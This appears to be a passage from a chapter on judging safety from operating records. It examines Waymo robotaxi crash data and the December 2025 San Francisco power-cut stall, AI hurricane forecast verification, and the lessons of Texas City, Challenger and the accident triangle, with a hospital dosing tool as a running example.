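If *P_A* and *P_B* are each 1 in 1,000 and *C* is 1 in 100,000, the result is about 1 in 91,000. Supporting that figure from service history alone would take about 270,000 failure-free demands. Supporting only *P_A* takes 3,000, and the evidence for *P_B* comes from mathematical proof and code review. The numbers are illustrative, and the chapter uses *C* as a rate per demand, although the British nuclear limit it comes from is per hour.

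A hospital could use its dosing tool as the complex part and a fixed maximum dose as the simple one, though the formula would then cover only overdoses above that maximum. Nearly all the remaining risk in the example comes from *C*, so a longer operating record for the dosing tool would barely improve the result. The hospital would do better to look for causes of failure shared by both parts, such as a wrong patient weight.

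Operating data can also show that a safety case is wrong. Suppose the case assumes that the tool makes one dangerous error in 1,000 answers and that pharmacists catch 80% of them. At 10,000 answers a month, the pharmacists should correct about eight errors. If they correct 20, the hospital has good reason to restrict the tool at once, because that many corrections would occur in only about one month in 4,000 if the assumptions were right. A fall to two corrections is harder to interpret, since either the tool has improved or the pharmacists are checking less carefully. The hospital can test which by planting some wrong doses and counting how many the pharmacists catch.

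Even a log with no information about correctness is useful, because it records what people ask. The National Research Council warns of "criticality creep", in which people come to depend on a system for more serious purposes than its designers intended. In its example, pilots may come to rely on a moving map in the cockpit that is not generally critical to flight. If emergency staff start using a dosing tool that the hospital approved for routine prescriptions, the share of urgent questions in the log will rise, and the hospital can reopen the safety case before anyone reports an error.

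## Service records that supported safety claims and records that misled

Waymo's driverless taxis and Google DeepMind's hurricane model have service records that come close to what certifiers ask for. In each case someone records what happened, counts the trials and compares the results with those of people doing the same job. The records of BP's Texas City refinery and NASA's space shuttle reassured the people in charge shortly before each had a disaster.

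### Waymo's crash record

Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, reports that its cars had driven 271.3 million miles with nobody at the wheel by the end of June 2026, in and around Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. It compares the cars' crashes, regardless of fault, with those of human drivers in the same areas.

| Crashes involving | Waymo, per million miles | Human benchmark, per million miles | Reduction | Approximate 95% interval |
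|---|---|---|---|---|
| A serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% | 85% to 99% |
| An airbag in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82% | 77% to 85% |
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% | 79% to 85% |

The intervals assume that crashes are independent and that the human rate is known exactly. The top row has the widest interval because Waymo had only three such crashes. But the benchmark predicts 58, and a gap that large is very unlikely to be due to chance.

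The human benchmark comes from police crash records and official mileage estimates. Waymo leaves out freeways and gives more weight to the parts of each city where its cars drive most. It also raises the human injury rate to account for the roughly one in three injury crashes not reported to police. It does not adjust the other two rows this way, which probably makes human drivers look safer there than they are. The mileage data do not allow a correction for time of day, and none of these cities gets much snow.

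The latest peer-reviewed analysis by Waymo's own researchers covers 56.7 million miles. The best independent check is *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026), from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research group funded by insurers. It covers about 50 million driverless Waymo miles from 2021 to 2024. Federal rules at the time required companies to report almost any contact, such as a parking-gate arm touching a car, while human drivers leave many real crashes unreported. The researchers therefore read the incident descriptions and judged whether a reasonable person would have called the police. They kept 22% of 736 crashes involving several companies.

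The analysis counted 64 crashes of driverless Waymo cars, or 1.28 per million miles, compared with 4.06 for human drivers. Waymo's rate was 68% lower, with a 95% interval of 60% to 75%. For crashes with nonfatal injuries, it was 81% lower. Waymo's cars very rarely ran into the vehicle in front, and the researchers thought the Waymo was clearly the main cause of only five of the 64 crashes. The results varied by city, from 76% lower in Phoenix to 35% lower in San Francisco and 3% higher in Austin, although the Austin figure is based on two crashes.

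The two analyses agree that Waymo crashes less often than human drivers, but they use very different human benchmarks. For injury crashes in the San Francisco area, Waymo's benchmark is 6.71 per million miles, while the one in the IIHS study by Teoh and colleagues is 1.27. Much of the gap must come from Waymo's adjustment for unreported crashes and its extra weight on dense districts, since the IIHS study made no such adjustment and covered the whole urban area. Across all cities, Waymo's own injury crash rate of 0.67 is 55% below even the lower IIHS benchmark of 1.49. This comparison is unfair to Waymo, because its figure includes injuries too minor for most people to report. The finding that Waymo crashes less often therefore looks secure, but the exact percentage depends heavily on the benchmark.

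Part of the reduction in injuries came from having fewer people in the cars. In the IIHS study, 31 of the 64 Waymo cars that crashed were empty. Waymo answers that its reduction in airbag crashes is about as large, and airbags go off whether or not anyone is in the car.

### Which drivers to compare with, and which cars

Teoh and colleagues point out that a car with a lower crash rate than the average driver's is not necessarily safe, because the average includes drunk, distracted and aggressive drivers. A city deciding whether to replace its taxi drivers with Waymo cars might want to compare Waymo's crash rate with theirs instead.

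In July 2026, researchers at Hunter College and the advocacy group Open Plans reported that Waymo's cars across the country had 1.5 times the rate of serious or fatal crashes of New York's for-hire vehicles (Nessen, 2026, *Are Waymo robotaxis actually safer than NYC Uber and taxi drivers?*). They have since retracted the comparison because of discrepancies in the city's data. It was already weak because it rested on only three Waymo crashes and 16 in New York, so the true ratio could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.4 to 5. *Are Waymos Really More Dangerous?* (Miller, 2026) reports that in one of the three Waymo crashes, a driver going 98 miles per hour hit a line of cars at a red light and killed someone in a car that then bumped an empty Waymo. The researchers' question is still a good one, but nobody has yet published the data to answer it.

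Waymo's record is also weak evidence about other companies. IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) notes that only Waymo publishes its driverless mileage, so outsiders cannot calculate the other companies' crash rates. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) instead compares the mix of crash types across every company that has to report. Its results are consistent with Waymo's, but a mix of types cannot show how often any company's cars crash. Cruise, a rival owned by General Motors, stopped driverless operation in October 2023, the same month one of its cars dragged a pedestrian whom another vehicle had thrown into its path.

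Waymo's 271.3 million miles combine many versions of its software and hardware. The company uses the total to check its methods after the fact. It relies on a separate set of tests and a safety case to decide whether a new version is safe enough to release.

### What the miles show about deaths

Waymo does not report deaths separately because, it says, it has not driven far enough to detect a difference. The IIHS data support this explanation. Human drivers in the study areas were involved in fatal crashes 4,895 times in about 222 billion miles, or once every 45 million miles. At that rate, Waymo's 50 million miles up to the end of 2024 would have produced about 1.1 fatal crashes. Teoh and colleagues found none, but a fleet with the same fatal crash rate as human drivers would have had a one-in-three chance of having none.

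At the human rate, Waymo would have had about six fatal crashes by June 2026. It recorded three crashes with a serious injury or death, so at most three were fatal, provided that it has obtained the police reports it needs to classify all its crashes.

| Fatal crashes among the three | Chance that a fleet with the human rate would do at least as well |
|---|---|
| 1 | 2% |
| 2 | 6% |
| 3 | 15% |

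One or two crashes therefore determine whether the evidence on deaths looks strong or weak. The expected six may also be an overestimate. Nearly half of Waymo's crashes in the IIHS study were on streets with speed limits of 25 miles per hour or less, compared with 8% of human drivers' crashes, which suggests that Waymo drives more on slow streets, where crashes kill fewer people. It is reasonable to expect that cars with 95% fewer serious crashes also kill fewer people, but the data on deaths do not yet confirm this.

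Zhao and colleagues give one death per 10 billion miles as an example of a stricter goal that driverless cars might eventually achieve. By the 3/*n* rule, showing that rate would take about 30 billion miles without a death, more than 100 times what Waymo has driven.

### The San Francisco power cut

On 20 December 2025, a fire at an electrical substation cut power to almost a third of San Francisco, and traffic lights went dark across the city. Waymo's cars are programmed to treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but they sometimes ask a remote worker to confirm that it is safe to go. According to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. But so many asked for confirmation at once that the requests backed up, and cars sat in the road waiting for an answer. The company eventually suspended the service.

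*San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage* (Wang, 2026) reports that city officials at a March hearing cited Waymo data showing nearly 1,600 stoppages of two minutes or more. The San Francisco County Transportation Authority (SFCTA) describes this as over 1,500 stalled robotaxis, but one car may have stopped several times. SFCTA also reports that people had to retrieve at least 63 cars by hand. Stalled cars delayed an ambulance for 40 minutes and blocked firefighters on their way to two fires, including the substation fire. Emergency staff who called Waymo for help once waited on hold for 53 minutes, according to KTVU's *Waymo faces scrutiny in San Francisco over past failures*.

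None of this appears in the crash rates. Waymo's figures include crashes in which someone runs into a stopped Waymo, but not cases in which a patient gets worse in a delayed ambulance. A stationary car is usually safe for the people inside it, and engineers had treated stopping as the safe response to uncertainty. But it is not safe for a city when hundreds of cars stop at the same time during an emergency, and here the loss of service was itself the dangerous failure.

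Philip Koopman, an expert on self-driving safety at Carnegie Mellon University, told Fortune (2025) that the trouble looked like an "operational management failure" rather than a fault in the cars' software. A surge in requests for remote help can cause such a failure. As an invented example, suppose 1,000 cars each ask for help once every two hours, and each request takes a worker one minute. Twenty workers can answer 1,200 requests an hour, more than twice the 500 they receive. If a power cut makes each car ask six times an hour, the same workers can answer only a fifth of the requests. At the hearing, Waymo declined to disclose how many remote workers it has for each car.

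Waymo says its confirmation rule had worked well in smaller power cuts. That record was real, but it came from events too small to overload the staff, much as Ariane 4's flights were too slow to trigger the overflow that destroyed Ariane 5. The company has since changed the software to alert the whole fleet to a regional power cut, so that cars can cross dark junctions without requesting confirmation. This should help with the next power cut. Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) raises the harder case of an earthquake, flood or fire in which hundreds of cars freeze. Waymo's December fixes do not show whether its service could handle such an emergency.

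### How forecasters tested AI on hurricanes

The US National Hurricane Center issues an official forecast every six hours for each tropical storm in its area. Each forecast gives the position of the storm's centre and its strongest winds at set times up to five days ahead. After the season, analysts reconstruct where each storm went and measure how far off every forecast was. They also score the computer models that forecasters use as guidance, using the same method.

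Some seasons have easier storms than others, so a small average error may be luck. Cangialosi, Martinez and colleagues (2026), in *Forecast Verification Report*, therefore also give each forecast a skill score. If *e_b* is the error of a simple baseline and *e_f* the error of the forecast, then

skill = 100% × (*e_b* − *e_f*) / *e_b*

The baseline for forecasting a storm's track is a model that uses only how past storms behaved and how the current one has been moving, not the weather around it. The official two-day forecasts for the Atlantic in 2025 had a skill of 72%, meaning their average error was 72% smaller than the baseline's.

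AI models joined this system in 2025. In the National Weather Service's *A Q&A with NHC Science Operation Officer Wallace Hogsett*, Hogsett explains that the center and its partners tested the models before using them for any operational decision. Forecasters then began to use them as one source of guidance among many while they gained experience. People still write the official forecast.

| | Track | Intensity (strongest winds) |
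|---|---|---|
| **Atlantic, 2025** | DeepMind slightly better than the official forecast from 12 to 72 hours ahead | Official errors larger than usual, in a season with many storms that strengthened rapidly |
| **Eastern Pacific, 2025** | DeepMind excelled from two to five days ahead | Official forecasts about as good as the best combinations of models |
| **Atlantic and Pacific, 2026, to 6 September** | DeepMind up to 30% better than the official forecast at five days | DeepMind about level with the official forecast |

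The 2026 figures come from Local 10's *The AI hurricane model that continues to blow away the competition* (2026), which uses calculations by James Franklin, a former branch chief at the center. They show that Hogsett's claim that the official forecast beats any individual model no longer holds for tracks.

The center issued 240 Atlantic forecasts in 2025, but these amount to fewer than 240 independent trials, because there were only 13 storms and forecasts for the same storm six hours apart tend to share their errors. The comparison also leaves out the first two storms, because DeepMind's forecasts were not yet available. A small lead in one basin could therefore be chance, while a lead that appears in two basins and again the next year is much more convincing.

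Evacuation planners need forecasts to be steady as well as accurate. As Hurricane Lowell approached Hawaii in September 2026, DeepMind's model had the smallest average track error, but its forecasts jumped back and forth between runs. The official forecast moved gradually east, and Franklin thought it had settled on the right track sooner. Local 10 notes that forecasters knowingly give up some accuracy for this steadiness, because people find it hard to act on a forecast that changes every six hours.

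### Record-breaking weather

AI weather models learn from decades of past weather, so there is good reason to doubt their forecasts of storms or heatwaves more extreme than any in those decades. *Numerical models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes* (Zhang, Fischer and colleagues, 2025) compared several leading AI models with the European weather centre's physics-based model. The AI models often did better on ordinary weather, but the physics-based model was better at forecasting record heat, cold and wind. The AI models tended to forecast extremes that were too mild, and their errors were larger when the weather broke the old record by more.

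An experiment by Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues (2025), in *Can AI weather models predict out-of-distribution gray swan tropical cyclones?*, shows one way this can happen. They removed all category 3 to 5 hurricanes from an AI model's training data and then asked it to forecast category 5 storms. It predicted that they would be much weaker. When they removed the strong storms from only one ocean basin, however, the model could forecast them there by drawing on what it had learned from storms of that strength in other basins.

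Newer models have narrowed the gap for hurricanes. Local 10's *AI weather models changing the hurricane forecast game* (2026) reports that the European centre's AI model predicted hurricane tracks very well in 2025 but had basically no skill at predicting intensity. A correction introduced in August 2026 cut its intensity error to about a third when the developers tested it on the 2025 storms, but it has not yet been proven on new ones. DeepMind's model already predicts intensity about as well as human forecasters. NOAA, the National Hurricane Center's parent agency, rated that model's track forecasts for Hurricane Melissa, a category 5 storm that hit Jamaica in October 2025, as comparable to or slightly better than the official ones.

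This does not show that AI models have overcome their problem with record-breaking weather. Melissa was extreme, but a model could have learned from earlier category 5 hurricanes. The season's scores are averages, which one unprecedented storm would hardly change. The official forecasts in 2025 also predicted rapid intensification better than the models did. In rapid intensification, a storm suddenly grows much stronger and people have little time to leave. An emergency planner can therefore rely on DeepMind's record for the track of a typical hurricane, but should still want a physics-based model and a human forecaster for an unusual one.

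### What the two sound records have in common

Both records come from the task people want to use the system for. Waymo's cars logged their miles as taxis in the cities the company serves, and DeepMind's system forecast real hurricanes. People also learn the outcomes from sources other than the system. Police reports and federal reporting rules reveal serious crashes, and a hurricane's path becomes obvious within days.

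The records also count both successes and failures. We can't judge a robotaxi service by three serious crashes without knowing whether its cars drove one million miles or 271 million, so it matters a lot that other robotaxi companies don't disclose their mileage. Each record has a baseline, so readers can tell whether a good result reflects a good system or an easy task.

Finally, both systems expanded in stages. Waymo drove 74,000 driverless miles in Phoenix in 2020 and 20.9 million there in 2024, and opened in other cities one at a time. Forecasters at the hurricane center reviewed AI guidance for a season before they came to rely on it. Each stage tested the system on a slightly wider range of conditions. The power cut shows the limit of this method, because emergencies did not grow steadily in size as the fleet did.

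### Texas City

On 23 March 2005, an explosion at BP's oil refinery in Texas City killed 15 workers and injured more than 170 other people. The year before, the refinery had recorded the lowest injury rate in its history, according to the US Chemical Safety Board, which investigated the accident.

BP then set up an independent panel under James Baker, a former US secretary of state. *The Report of the BP U.S. Refineries Independent Safety Review Panel* (2007) concluded that the company had mistaken falling injury rates for a sign that it was controlling its major hazards. Injury rates mostly reflect slips, falls, cuts and strains, which a company can reduce with handrails, gloves and training. Preventing an explosion depends on other things, such as working sensors, sound pipes and enough experienced staff during a start-up. BP had made progress in preventing everyday injuries but had neglected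 the measures that prevent explosions.

The record was accurate but measured a risk other than explosions. Even years without an explosion would have been only weak evidence of safety, since a refinery with a 1-in-50 chance of an explosion each year has an 82% chance of going a decade without one.

The site had better evidence available. On the day of the explosion, operators overfilled a tower while restarting it. A gauge showed the liquid level falling when it was rising, and a separate high-level alarm did not sound. The Chemical Safety Board found that the liquid had risen abnormally high in most start-ups of that tower over the previous five years, and that flammable vapour had escaped from the same vent stack before. Managers had not treated these events as warnings. Three workers had also died in accidents at the refinery in 2004, the year of the record low injury rate.

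### Challenger

The space shuttle *Challenger* broke apart shortly after launch on 28 January 1986, killing its crew of seven. Rubber O-rings had failed to seal a joint in one of the solid-fuel boosters, and hot gas escaped through it. The physicist Richard Feynman, a member of the commission that investigated the disaster, gave his own view in *Personal Observations on the Reliability of the Shuttle* (1986), an appendix to the commission's report.

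Feynman found that working engineers put the chance of losing a shuttle at roughly 1 in 100 flights, while NASA's management put it at 1 in 100,000. If the managers were right, NASA could have launched a shuttle every day for almost 300 years and expected to lose only one. All 24 flights before the Challenger disaster had returned safely. By the rule of three, 24 successes support an upper bound of about 1 in 8 on the chance of loss per flight. They could not show whether the engineers or the managers were right, since a shuttle with a 1-in-100 chance of failure per flight would complete 24 flights 79% of the time.

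Hot gas had eroded O-rings on several of the shuttle flights that counted as successes, in one case by a third of the ring's radius. Officials argued that the ring would have had to erode three times as far before it failed, and they called this a safety factor of three. Feynman objected that the designers had not expected the rings to erode at all. If a beam in a bridge cracks a third of the way through under a load it was built to carry, he wrote, the bridge has no safety factor, even though it is still standing. Each time a shuttle came back with damaged O-rings, NASA took its return as evidence that the damage was acceptable.

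*Challenger* also flew in conditions outside its record. The air was about 15°F colder than at any earlier launch, and cold makes rubber stiff and slow to seal. The night before, engineers at the company that made the boosters argued against launching. The commission later noted that people considering the effect of temperature had looked only at flights with damaged O-rings. Those flights took place on both warm and cold days, so no pattern was visible. The pattern appears when the undamaged flights are included. All four flights with joints colder than 65°F had damage, compared with three of about 20 warmer flights. The engineers were right about the cold, but the comparison left out the successful flights, which would have been their best evidence.

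### Whether small failures predict large ones

NASA should have taken the damaged O-rings more seriously, because they were small failures with the same cause as the disaster. BP read too much into the decline in slips and cuts at Texas City, which had little to do with the explosion. Many safety programmes have failed to distinguish small failures that share a cause with disasters from those that don't, because of an idea called the accident triangle.

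Herbert Heinrich, who worked for an American insurance company, proposed the accident triangle in *Industrial Accident Prevention* (1931). He estimated that for every accident causing a major injury, there were 29 causing minor injuries and 300 causing none. In 1969, Frank Bird analyzed about 1.75 million accident reports from 297 companies and found 600 near misses for every serious injury. Neither ratio shows that reducing the accidents at the bottom of the triangle will reduce those at the top, because minor accidents outnumber fatal ones in almost any activity, whatever causes them. Fred Manuele, a safety engineer who reviewed Heinrich's work in 2011, also pointed out that nobody can check the original figures because the records no longer exist.

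A simple calculation shows how the idea can fail. Suppose a plant has these two hazards:

| | Incidents a year | Chance that one is fatal | Expected deaths a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slips and falls | 100 | 1 in 10,000 | 0.01 |
| Releases of flammable gas | 2 | 1 in 50 | 0.04 |
| Total | 102 | | 0.05 |

Halving the plant's slips and falls would cut its recorded incidents by 49% but its expected deaths by only 10%, while halving its gas releases would cut incidents by 1% and expected deaths by 40%. A manager whose bonus depends on the number of incidents would choose to reduce slips and falls.

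Some evidence supports the accident triangle. Yorio and Moore (2018) studied more than 25,000 American mining sites over 13 years and found that sites with more of the less serious accidents were more likely to have a death. That makes sense if poor management causes both. Bellamy (2015) examined about 23,000 serious accidents at Dutch workplaces and sorted them by hazard. The ratio of fatal to non-fatal accidents varied greatly between hazards, but within each hazard, such as falls from a height, large and small accidents had similar causes.

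Other studies found no such relation, or the opposite one. Saloniemi and Oksanen (1998) found that in Finnish construction, years with more reported accidents tended to have fewer deaths. Barnett and Wang (2000) found that passengers on American airlines with more non-fatal incidents had, if anything, a slightly lower risk of death. Deaths are so rare in aviation that this weak correlation may be due to chance, but it doesn't support ranking airlines by their minor incidents. Reporting habits could explain part of both results, because careful companies record more of their small failures.

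The studies suggest that small failures are useful warnings when they share a cause with the large ones and people report them consistently. A total that mixes different hazards is a much poorer guide. The same caution applies to the takeovers that driverless-car companies record in testing, when a human driver takes control from the software. Zhao and colleagues consider the trend in takeovers useful for planning but unsuitable for safety claims. The number of takeovers can also fall because test drivers have come to trust the software.

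Outages of a hospital's dosing assistant are like the slips at Texas City. They are easy to count and worth reducing, but they are rarely linked to an overdose. A misplaced decimal point that multiplies the dose of a drug with a wide safety margin by ten is more like a damaged O-ring. The patient is unharmed and the hospital records no injury, but the same error could kill someone taking a different drug.
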